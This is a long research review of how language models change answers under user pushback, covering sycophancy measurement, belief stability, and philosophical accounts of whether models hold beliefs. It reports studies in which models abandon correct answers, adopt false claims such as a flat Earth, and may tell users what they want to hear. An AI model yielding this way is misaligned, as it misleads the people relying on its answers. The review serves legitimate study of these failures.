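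Llama-3.1-8B avoided the trade-off on questions about obscure facts, improving on all three measures. Training for both goals at once also helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set.

The two rates are hard to compare, because they differ in both the message and the questions. Pressure always met a right answer and evidence always met a wrong one. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, use the same kinds of pressure against right and wrong answers. These answers still belong to different questions, so a model that holds its wrong answers less firmly can look more discerning than it is. If H is how often the model gives way when the user is right, and F how often it does so when the user is wrong, then

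d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model favours users who are right more strongly over users who are wrong, and a lower c means that it gives way more readily overall. Suppose one model gives way to 60 per cent of right users and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and another to 90 and 60 per cent (the figures are invented). The second abandons three times as many right answers, but d′ is almost the same, at 1.09 and 1.03. What differs is c, at 0.29 and −0.77.

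A model can discriminate in this way even when the user gives no reasons, because it can work through the question again. Of the seven models in the experiment, only the two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family did this well. Citing a source the models could not look up made five of them more likely to give way and four worse at discriminating. Instructing models to change an answer only on checkable grounds mostly affected how readily they gave way and improved discrimination in only one.

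Frontier models show the same link between resisting users and resisting evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the same suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Half of these suggestions were correct, so Opus 5's resistance, which looks like a strength, also made it miss many useful corrections.

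Yielding to users and accepting corrections seem to be linked in the models' weights as well as in their behaviour. Shapira and colleagues used only examples of yielding to users to pick out 1,000 weights in each of two small open models, then set those weights to zero. The models yielded less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their performance on other tasks hardly changed. Much of what looks like deference to the user may therefore be a general tendency to use whatever information is in the context.

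Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience. Four frontier models followed a user's false claim about as often when only an independent grader would see the reply as when the user would. That suggests the models weren't adapting their replies to please the user, but in both cases the prompt stated that only accuracy counted, which may have removed any reason to do so.

All of these comparisons need a rule for when a change is justified. Shapira and colleagues judge a change by the support the model had for it at the time, not by whether the new answer is right, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless claim is sometimes true. The researcher also has to score the claim itself and ignore polite wording such as apologies. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that 58.7 per cent of replies containing an apology still maintained the original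 claim, not far below the 68.1 per cent among replies without one.

### Firm and loose answers

The same message can be a good reason for an unsure person to switch and a poor one for someone who is certain. Bayes' rule shows why. If an answer is favoured over its rival by some odds, evidence for the rival divides those odds by a fixed factor. In logarithms:

log-odds after = log-odds before − log(strength of the evidence)

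If evidence is three times as likely when the rival answer is right, it divides the odds on the current answer by three. An answer held at 60 per cent has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.5 to 1, so the rival is now more likely. An answer held at 95 per cent has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to about 6 to 1, or 86 per cent, so it remains more likely than the rival. A reasonable listener should therefore change an answer more often when they were less confident in it.

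Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, built a test called MUSE on this idea. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4) and measured how scattered the answers were:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of trials in which the model chose option a. H is 0 if the model always chose the same option and 1 if it split its choices evenly between two options. The researchers then gave the model a shorter list of options, let it answer, and proposed a wrong option that was not on the list. They call switching at H = 0 "pure sycophancy" and switching at higher values "uncertainty-driven conformity". The table shows how often models switched, in per cent.

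| Questions | Average of seven models, H = 0 | Average, H above 0 | GPT-5.4, H = 0 | GPT-5.4, H above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B switched its answer on 7.0 per cent of the economics questions it was certain about and 77.2 per cent of the others. Pooling all the questions would therefore count many switches caused by ordinary doubt as flattery.

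"Pure sycophancy" is a strong name for the switches that remain at H = 0, though. The researchers drew the proposed option at random from the wrong answers on the original list of ten. If a model had always chosen that answer, switching to it was only a return to its own view. Otherwise, a model with H = 0 had never chosen it. But the main experiment introduced the option neutrally, as an alternative to consider, and asked the model to decide between the two answers. A model might take an option introduced late in an exam as a hint. Such a switch is hard to justify, but the design does not show that it came from a wish to please.

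Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured certainty and influence on the same scale. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to the finished chat models. They used two quantities:

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

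The answer can change to the suggested one only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. The researchers sorted each model's right answers into five groups by the size of that gap.

When "I think the answer is X" came in the same message as the question, the push varied by at most a factor of two or three between the groups, while the gap grew much more. Firm answers therefore flipped far less often, as they should. When the model answered first and the user then sent the same sentence as a reply, chat models switched on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when it came with the question. For most of them, greater certainty reduced switching only a little. The OLMo-2 chat models switched on every one of their firmest answers. The exception was Qwen2.5's chat model, which switched on nearly all of its loosest answers but only about a quarter of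 its firmest.

Yao and colleagues conclude that a model that updates firm and loose answers equally is complying rather than responding to evidence. "Equally" has to refer to how often the answers flip, because Bayes' rule prescribes an equal shift in log-odds for a message of fixed strength. An equal flip rate is suspicious but not decisive, since overwhelming evidence would also flip every answer. The criterion works here because "I think the answer is X" is weak evidence, and because the same words had much less effect when they came with the question. But the Llama-3.1 base model flipped about half its answers at every level of firmness, so it would count as compliant even though nobody had trained it to be agreeable.

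These were small models that answered without reasoning. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models and divided logic puzzles by whether a model could usually solve them before any pushback. On puzzles that took many clues to check, the models adopted the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations when they could solve the puzzle and 35.5 per cent when they couldn't. When two of the models ran with maximum reasoning, their rates on these puzzles fell from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent to zero. On well-established facts, the models adopted the wrong answer only 1.3 per cent of the time, so a current model would seldom change its answer from Canberra to Sydney.

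Yielding more often when unsure is a sign of reasonable updating, but a model can still update by the wrong amount. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave criticism far more weight than was warranted.

### From words to actions

Someone who has really accepted a new view normally applies it in other situations. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* therefore tested what models did as well as what they said. Before and after a conversation, each model chose between two opposing statements. In a separate task, it chose an action or a software tool that implied one side, much as picking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. Another model judged which side the choice implied.

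In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of moral dilemmas and questions about whether to help with risky requests. In the reading condition, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing and then answered survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of positions and actions that changed.

| Model | Positions after debate | Actions after debate | Positions after reading | Actions after reading |
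|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

After debate, GPT-5's words changed more often than its actions, while the reverse was true of Claude 4 Sonnet. These totals don't show whether either model acted on the particular positions it had adopted. If GPT-5's two percentages cover the same cases, at least 14.1 per cent of those cases changed in words only. But because the percentages add up to less than 100, the share of cases where both words and actions changed could be anywhere from zero to 40.6 per cent.

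The paper explains the mismatch by saying that stated beliefs reflect internal representations, while actions also depend on the task and on safety constraints. It didn't measure those representations, and it acknowledges in a footnote that a model's internal belief may match neither its words nor its actions. A simpler explanation is that the statement and the tool choice are responses to different prompts, and a model may start out nearly evenly split on one but strongly favor one option on the other. The same push would then change only the response that was nearly even.

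The changes also do not show that the models had responded to evidence. In a further test, the researchers removed the sentences in the reading that were most similar in meaning to the survey question. After conservative texts, Grok 4's positions shifted in 90.0 per cent of cases both with the full text and with the 200 closest sentences removed. The researchers attribute the shifts to the overall framing of the material. Similarity is a rough guide to relevance, so some useful evidence may have remained in the texts.

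Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, tested how evidence and pressure affect both a model's stated judgment and the action it recommends. They wrote 36 scenarios, such as a decision about antibiotics for a patient, and added a relevant fact, a demand from an interested party, both or neither. On a scale from −1 to 1, the fact moved Qwen3-8B's judgment by 0.35 and the demand moved it by 0.12. The demand moved its recommended action by 0.18, while the fact had no clear effect (−0.04). This difference between judgment and action depends on how it is measured. When Guo and Cui compared different controls in the same scenarios, evidence outweighed pressure in Qwen's actions too.

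Models can also keep following a rule about their actions even when they give up correct answers. Basta and colleagues had their seven models work as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account only after the system had verified the user. Five never broke this rule, including some that readily gave up correct answers to questions. They probably held firm because they had an explicit rule to follow, which a trivia question doesn't provide.

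An agent can change how it acts without having accepted a new view. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) persuaded agents on a controversial topic and then gave them unrelated work. The agents' web research took 56 per cent longer than in the baseline, but how easily an agent was persuaded did not reliably predict how much its work changed. A change in action counts as a sign of acceptance only if it matches the content of the new view.

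### One reversed answer through all three tests

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how many tiles are in 17 boxes of 24. The chatbot says 418. The builder replies that the answer is 408, and the chatbot agrees. The new answer is correct, but the chatbot may have repeated the builder's number instead of recalculating.

To find out, a researcher returns to the point just before the builder's reply and continues the conversation from there many times, varying the builder's reply. The table gives invented results for two chatbots that both said 408 in the original conversation.

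| Test | What the researcher does | Chatbot A (%) | Chatbot B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | says 408 and shows that 340 + 68 = 408 | switches: 96 | switches: 96 |
| Evidence | says 408 without working | switches: 60 | switches: 95 |
| Evidence | says 428 without working | switches: 4 | switches: 94 |
| Certainty | suggests a wrong product where the chatbot was unsure | switches: 30 | switches: 95 |
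| Certainty | suggests a wrong product where the chatbot was certain | switches: 2 | switches: 94 |
| Spread | after the working, asks it to fill in an order for 18 boxes | enters 432: 93 | enters 432: 91 |

Chatbot A follows the calculation, often finds its own mistake when the builder merely objects, and seldom accepts a wrong number. It also keeps answers it was sure of. Chatbot B accepts whatever number the builder gives. A reader could not distinguish the two from the top row alone, and a benchmark that counted only accepted corrections would have ranked B well above A because of the second row.

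The order form doesn't distinguish them either. Both can add another box of 24 to the 408 in the transcript and get 432, whatever made them write 408. If B had agreed to 408 and then ordered 442 tiles, the researcher would know that the correction had changed only the reply. The spread test can therefore expose a shallow change, but passing it gives little evidence of why the answer changed. The researcher needs the comparison with 428 to find that out.

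These tests can't show for certain what explains the original reply. Chatbot A also accepts a few wrong numbers, so it may have switched to 408 without checking. The tests show what a chatbot's answers depend on over many runs, which makes one explanation of a single answer more likely than another.

### Reasonable is not the same as believed

A critic could object that psychologists wanted to know whether the student believes that the capital is Sydney, while these tests measure whether she had good reason to say so. A person can have either the belief or the good reason without the other. The student may sincerely believe the answer just because her friend sounded sure, which is private acceptance for a bad reason. A clerk may write down the manager's correct total, with the working shown, while still privately thinking it is wrong. The evidence test would pass the clerk's answer even though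 it is public compliance.

The objection is right about the word "compliance", which implies that the model still holds its earlier view. Yao and colleagues report flat flip rates, which show that a model's certainty hardly affected its answer. But a model that adopted the last answer it was given would also produce flat rates, and it would have no earlier view left. Guo and colleagues go too far in the same way when they compare switching at H = 0 to normative influence in people. A high switching rate under weak evidence shows that a model is too easily moved, which is a fault whether or not it still holds its earlier view.

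The tests therefore can no longer catch a model that works out one answer and gives another. This is a major limitation for researchers who want to detect deception, who still need to use hidden reasoning or activations despite the difficulties of both.

The tests are also less reliable when no evidence decides the question. Yang and colleagues found that models endorsed the user's preferred option in 77.0 per cent of conversations about personal choices, and it's hard to say what the right figure would be. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas with a seven-point scale between two options, and then an argument for a different position. The models moved 30 to 50 per cent of the way to that position when it was one or two points away, and 7 to 24 per cent when it was four or more points away. People also resist distant views more, but that doesn't make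 either amount correct. GPT-5's debates are similarly hard to judge, because it may be sensible to change one's mind about a moral dilemma after ten rounds of argument.

Even on factual questions, someone has to decide how much weight a chatbot should give a user's claim. Shapira and colleagues leave this open because it depends on what the chatbot is used for. A medical chatbot should probably give more weight to a physician's correction than to a patient's guess, if it can distinguish between the two users.

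In return, the tests can distinguish the effect of bare insistence from the effect of a worked calculation, which a retest in a fresh conversation cannot do. A model also can't pass them by never changing its answer. The builder with the tiles mainly needs a chatbot that accepts a correct total and resists a wrong one, and the tests can identify one whether or not it has beliefs.

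## Whether a model has beliefs apart from its answers in context

Private acceptance is a change of belief, so anyone who asks whether a chatbot has privately accepted a claim needs to know whether it believes anything. Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on a chatbot that says "Canberra", switches to "Sydney" when a user insists, and says "Canberra" again in the next conversation.

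### Belief as a pattern of responses

Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, such as saying it when asked, acting on it and feeling surprised if it turns out to be false. On this account, a belief is much like a personality trait. An extravert is someone who tends to act and feel as extraverts do, whatever goes on in her brain, and the machinery underlying a belief likewise doesn't matter as long as it supports the pattern.

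Feeling surprised takes consciousness, and Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief does too. To discuss machines without settling whether they are conscious, he defines "belief*", with an asterisk, which drops that requirement. A language model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. It consistently says so when asked directly.
2. It often says so when the fact matters to something else it is writing.
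3. It rarely denies the fact or claims not to know.
4. It draws the obvious conclusions from the fact when they matter to its replies.
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against the fact comes up.

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron and then, a few lines later, cobalt. But he found models very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Models have improved a good deal since, so more of their answers probably meet the conditions now.

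For a stateless model, the pattern is the whole map from contexts to answers, p(y | x, c; θ) for every possible context c. The user who insists that the capital is Sydney gets one answer from this map without changing it, so the episode can't be private acceptance by the model as a whole. It does give some information about the belief* the model had beforehand. Insistence alone is hardly new evidence, so a model that drops "Canberra" whenever someone objects does not meet the fifth condition.

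Some exceptions are excusable, though. Schwitzgebel points out that a person who finds a garment hideous might not say so to a sensitive friend who has just bought it. If the chatbot says "Sydney" to the insistent user but still tells him that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra, most of the pattern is intact, and "public compliance" would be a fair description of the "Sydney" answer.

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

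Interpretationists also judge by behaviour, but they ask which beliefs and desires together would best explain it. If a man takes an umbrella, we suppose that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. Neither the belief nor the desire would explain this alone. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether the behaviour of chatbots needs this kind of explanation. Programming agents are a promising case because they make a plan, test their code and try something else when a test fails. But users give these agents their goals, and each session normally starts with no memory of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

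They think instability may be the most serious problem. If small changes in wording change what a model does, it is hard to describe the model as pursuing one goal based on one set of beliefs. They suggest two possible replies, which lead to opposite conclusions about the chatbot that says "Sydney".

Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent in this conversation may then have come to believe that the capital is Sydney, while the agent in the next never took part in the dispute. Or perhaps a single desire, such as pleasing the user, persists across all the conversations. The model would then have believed throughout that the capital is Canberra and told the user what he wanted to hear. Goldstein and Levinstein write that, on this second reading, instability is evidence of lying.

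An interpretationist would choose the reading that predicts more of the model's behaviour. If a model yields mainly from a tendency to please, it should yield less when the user can't see its reply. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues found that several models did yield less in this case, but Shapira and colleagues found almost no difference in theirs, so a general tendency to please doesn't explain all yielding.

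### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and helps to produce behaviour. On this view, two systems could behave alike even if only one of them had beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that researchers should look inside language models, both because researchers can read every activation and because some standard ways of finding out what people believe don't carry over to models. Economists, for example, pay people for accurate forecasts, but it is unclear whether a model would care about money.

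Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for an internal state that resembles belief. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Criterion | What it requires | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly marks true claims as true on subjects the model should know | Other properties, such as being widely believed, fit the same data |
| Coherence | Rewordings, negations and combinations of claims get results that fit together | Some probes fell from over 80 per cent accuracy to between 40 and 60 per cent when the test included negations |
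| Uniformity | The state works in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects | The direction that separates true from false can differ even between closely related kinds of statement |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces its output | Nobody fully understands how a model arrives at its output |

A researcher can test whether a model uses a state by changing the state and looking for the effect. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If the researcher pushes its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

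Private acceptance would mean that the model now internally marks "The capital is Sydney" as true, instead of "The capital is Canberra", and uses the new marking in its answers. In public compliance, the answer would change but the marking would stay the same. The truth probes described earlier were an attempt to measure this difference.

But uniformity, as Herrmann and Levinstein define it, applies across subjects, not across moments in a conversation. They discuss stability over time separately and leave open what to require, suggesting only that it may be reasonable to expect some of a model's beliefs to survive new information within a conversation. Stability is the most pressing requirement for studying pushback. Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe's readings on chakras reversed during a conversation while its readings on general facts remained stable. So even if a state does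 well on all four criteria in fresh conversations, we may still not know, a few turns into another conversation, whether the belief has changed or the probe has stopped tracking it.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a state must also have the purpose of representing the world accurately to count as a belief. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas a person who imagines being a chef makes no mistake if she isn't one. In a model trained only to predict text, the internal states serve to predict text, so a false representation of the world isn't defective if it predicts the text well. They therefore deny that such a model has beliefs, even if its states represent the world.

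They think that later training for truthfulness can give the states a new purpose and so turn them into beliefs. But they acknowledge that human raters can reward only what seems true to them. Raters may also reward agreement. If they do, the states behind "Sydney" could be doing what training shaped them to do without being aimed at the truth about capitals.

### Belief or working assumption

Even a state that passes these tests might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it. Accepting a claim in this sense means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. For example, a lawyer can assume throughout a trial that her client is innocent, whatever she privately thinks. Bratman's acceptance is almost the opposite of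 private acceptance, despite the similar name.

A working assumption also guides what a person says and has to fit with her other assumptions, so it can meet most of the criteria for belief. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can distinguish working assumptions from beliefs. According to philosophers, beliefs follow the evidence and stay much the same across settings, whereas working assumptions change with what is at stake. We can observe this difference only by watching behaviour in many settings.

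Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Someone who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would never learn that flight exists. It makes more sense to watch birds fly first and then ask what the feathers contribute. For a language model, they propose treating the conversation as its environment and varying the wording, the earlier text and the available tools. They accept work on activations but want its hypotheses to come from behaviour. They argue that much of this research can go ahead without settling whether models have mental states.

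Their distinction adds a possibility that the student and her friend did not raise. The chatbot that says "Sydney" may have adopted the claim as a premise for this conversation, as it would if the user had asked for help with a novel set in an alternative Australia. A researcher could test this by raising the stakes, for example by having the user mention that he is about to book a non-refundable flight to visit the national parliament. A chatbot that had come to believe the claim would tell him to fly to Sydney, while one that had only been going along with a premise would have a good reason to drop it. The test isn't decisive, because a model might also drop a new belief if the message sounds like a request to check the facts.

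### Answers that belong to a character

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds described a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the statement "The capital is Sydney" belongs to a character, and the model produces what such a character would say next. The model need not settle on one character, because the conversation so far usually fits many and the next reply can come from any of them. Similarly, in the Hangman experiments, a model with only the transcript usually had no particular secret word.

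Private acceptance is then a fact about a character in the story. The conversation may fit a character the user has persuaded just as well as one who has given up arguing. If nothing in the text or the weights favours one reading, there may be no answer to which character is speaking.

Shanahan also made a more general argument in 2022, that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because, at bottom, it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people came to track the truth along the way. Predicting text could have a similar side effect, since it is easier to continue a physics textbook if you represent some physics. The reply counts against the claim that prediction rules out belief, but it does little against the role-play view, because a model can represent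 the facts about Australia and still use them to write a character who gets them wrong.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Measurement can address some of this disagreement. If a model has something like a belief about an uncertain matter, its answers to different questions about that matter should be consistent with one another. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict those answers.

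The study used three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. Each kind had 500 cases, with 16 prompts for each case. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or as a range. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

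Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets. For example, in one prompt the model might have to test if the probability of disease was above one third. Another might count a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test, and a third might offer a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. Someone who wanted the best average result would make the same choice in all three.

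Let z be the model's supposed degree of belief, between 0 and 1. For each yes/no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assumed

logit p(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants for that prompt. The condition βⱼ > 0 means that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without restrictions of this kind the test would be empty, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any set of answers.

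They estimated the constants on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the model's probability judgments to predict its decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgments. For the most capable of the nine models, these predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable improvement.

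For the best models, the predictions also held for kinds of prompt and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had left out when estimating the constants. The probability these models stated gave, by itself, over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers together. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief before saying yes when the decision was presented as a bet. They may have had some degree of belief without being able to turn it into consistent numbers.

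An interpretationist and Schwitzgebel should both find this pattern impressive, because it is the kind that makes talk of belief useful. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every number and still deny that the model believes anything. We also learn little from their experiment about how the model responds to pushback, because all 16 prompts contained the same description of the case and nobody disputed the model's answers.

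A researcher could extend the method to pushback, though. After a user insists, without giving a reason, that the patient is healthy, the researcher would put each of the 16 prompts to a separate copy of the conversation. If only the stated probability fell, the change would be superficial. If a lower z predicted all 16 answers, the user would have changed something that works like a degree of belief, at least while his message stayed in the context. Even a coherent shift would not prove private acceptance, because a model could comply by giving every answer as if the user were right.

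### How well a belief survives among others

A model can assign the same probability to two claims even when its belief in one is much easier to change. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also treats it as plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable.

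They turned this idea into a score. A probe sorted statements into those the model represented as true, as false and as neither, and the researchers counted the first group as its beliefs. For a belief P, they took every other statement x that the probe had not classed as false, and probed the sentence "Given x, P." The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x with p(P | x) > t) / (number of all x),

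where t is the lowest probability of truth that the probe gave to any of the model's beliefs. A score of 1 means that no single x pushes P down to that threshold.

The experiment covered 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the meanings of words. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same claims tended to be unusually fragile across models, though the correlations were modest, with medians from 0.23 to 0.31.

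Dies and colleagues then tested whether stability predicts how much a model's confidence moves under pushback. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability and had a user challenge each one three times. On average, confidence moved more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians of one to three percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval included zero in 24 combinations, and in one the effect clearly went the other way. The measure counted movement in either direction, including towards greater confidence.

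This is weak evidence that a claim is harder to shift when it fits well with a model's other beliefs. If the link holds up, it would support using the word "belief", because we would not expect to see it in a model that only produced isolated answers. But the scores depend on the choice of probe, and a high score is not always good, since a false belief that survives every challenge also counts as very stable.

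### Core beliefs under sustained challenge

People hold some beliefs so firmly that they would rather distrust an argument than give them up. If a clever stranger argued that 2 + 2 = 5, most of us would assume the argument contained a mistake, even if we couldn't find it. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether language models protect any claims in this way.

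Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. A user began with one of five false statements: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, evolution is false, or 2 + 2 = 5. The user then pressured the model without offering evidence about the claim itself. In some messages, the user told the model that it only repeated its training data. In others, the user appealed to friendship, turned the model's earlier concessions against it or accused it of arguing evasively. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or openly withheld judgment.

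All 16 models eventually gave way. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the early challenges and gave way only after longer exchanges. In these exchanges, newer models typically conceded that they couldn't verify their own training, then applied that concession to the claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims did not work as core beliefs under these conditions.

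The design limits how much we can infer. One failure in five runs was enough for a model to count as failing, and the paper gives no rates. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether a dialogue stopped once the model gave way or continued for 20 turns, so it is hard to tell how long the changes lasted. Nobody put people through the same script. A model counted as giving way only if it dropped the claim. This guarantees the result Sokol and colleagues point out, that no model, at the moment it gave way, kept the claim while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument.

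In one message, the user asked almost explicitly for private acceptance, telling the model that suspending its belief to be accommodating was not enough and that it should genuinely adopt the user's position. A model can respond to such a demand only with more text. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a world in which the sun circles overhead like a lamp. Drawing conclusions from a claim is one of Schwitzgebel's signs of belief*, but novelists also draw conclusions from premises they don't believe.

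### Who the believer is

The user who got GPT-4o to agree that the Earth is flat did not change what it told anyone else. Whether GPT-4o accepted the claim therefore depends on what "GPT-4o" refers to. Smolin and Wilder, citing a 2025 manuscript by David Chalmers among other works, list three candidates from recent philosophy: the model as defined by its weights, a single instance (the weights together with the text of one conversation), and the model while it plays a particular persona.

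| Who the believer is | How long it lasts | Verdict on the chatbot that said "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | until the next training | They have accepted nothing, because nothing in them changed |
| The instance | until the conversation ends | It may have accepted the claim, if its later answers rely on it |
| The persona | as long as the model plays the character, perhaps in many conversations | It may only have acted in character, if training built it to agree with users |

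The weights already contained the tendency to say "Sydney" after this kind of message, so the episode only revealed it. The instance's context, however, now contains the dispute. If the instance later recommends a Sydney hotel to someone visiting the government, the claim functions as a belief for the rest of the conversation. If the persona is an agreeable assistant, its yielding is evidence of its manners and only very weak evidence of its view of Australia.

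A fresh conversation is a poor retest whether the believer is the weights or the instance. The same weights are present both times, but the first conversation can't have changed them. It can change the instance, but that instance isn't there for the retest. The student is there both times and can keep any change from the first session.

Smolin and Wilder measured how far instances of one model differ. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times without stating a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning in several copies and asked every copy for a probability. About half of the variation in answers to a given case came from differences in the starting reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, but answers that shared the same starting reasoning were usually better predictors.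 Instances of a model therefore have much in common in how they would answer a case, though their separate reasoning can make their answers differ.

Some philosophers doubt that an instance can change its beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that you believe something only if you can change your mind in response to strong evidence. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so they can't meet this condition. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that philosophers distinguish dispositional beliefs, which a person has even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a model, the weights would store dispositional beliefs and the activations would carry occurrent ones. Since activations respond to evidence in the context, a model could meet Helton's condition for occurrent beliefs.

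Hofweber and colleagues are stricter, finding it unclear what could count as evidence for a language model and describing changes to its beliefs as imposed from outside by training or editing. This makes sense if the beliefs belong to the weights, but it seems too strict for an instance, whose answer can depend on whether the user works through a sum or merely insists on an answer.

Experiments can't settle whether to attribute beliefs to a model's weights or to the instance in a single conversation. A developer who worries that one user could mislead the next should look at the weights, while a user who relies on the rest of a conversation cares about the instance. A researcher should choose between them before running the test, because choosing afterwards would make it possible to justify almost any conclusion.

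### Whether there are only answers in context

This might suggest that a model has no beliefs, only answers that depend on context. A good argument for this is that every answer is a draw from p(y | x, c; θ), and nobody can remove the context c, since even a bare question is a context.

Attempts to define a model's strength of belief run into the same problem. Hofweber and colleagues define it through the model's replies to the question "Is it the case that p?":

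credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model would say yes with probability 0.72, no with probability 0.08 and something else otherwise, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. Hofweber and colleagues call this revealed belief and note that it would not work for a model that can lie. If we put a user's insistence before the question, the same calculation gives a different number, and there is no reason in the formula to treat 0.9 as the model's real credence.

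But people also always answer in some context. The students who wrote their answers privately in Asch's experiment still expected him to compare those answers with the majority's, and nobody concludes that they had no view about the lines. Similarly, sugar dissolves only in a liquid, but its solubility is a fact about sugar. If a model says "Canberra" in nearly every context and drops it only when someone insists otherwise, that is a fact about the model. Smolin and Wilder's results show that such regularities can be simple enough for a researcher to predict answers they haven't seen.

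A harder question is which regularities to count as beliefs. A model also reliably says that the Earth is flat when someone asks it to play a flat-earther. Averaging over contexts doesn't settle this, because the average depends on how common each context is. Suppose a model says "Canberra" 90 per cent of the time when nobody objects and 30 per cent of the time after pushback. The same model then averages 89.4 per cent if one conversation in a hundred contains pushback and 60 per cent if half of them do.

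Schwitzgebel's approach does better here because it judges which exceptions are excusable instead of taking an average. Playing a flat-earther on request is clearly excusable. Giving in to a user who merely insists is less clearly so, and the more often a model does it, the weaker the case that it holds the belief. On some questions, a model has no consistent answer to begin with. When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose one, sometimes the other, and sometimes declined to choose.

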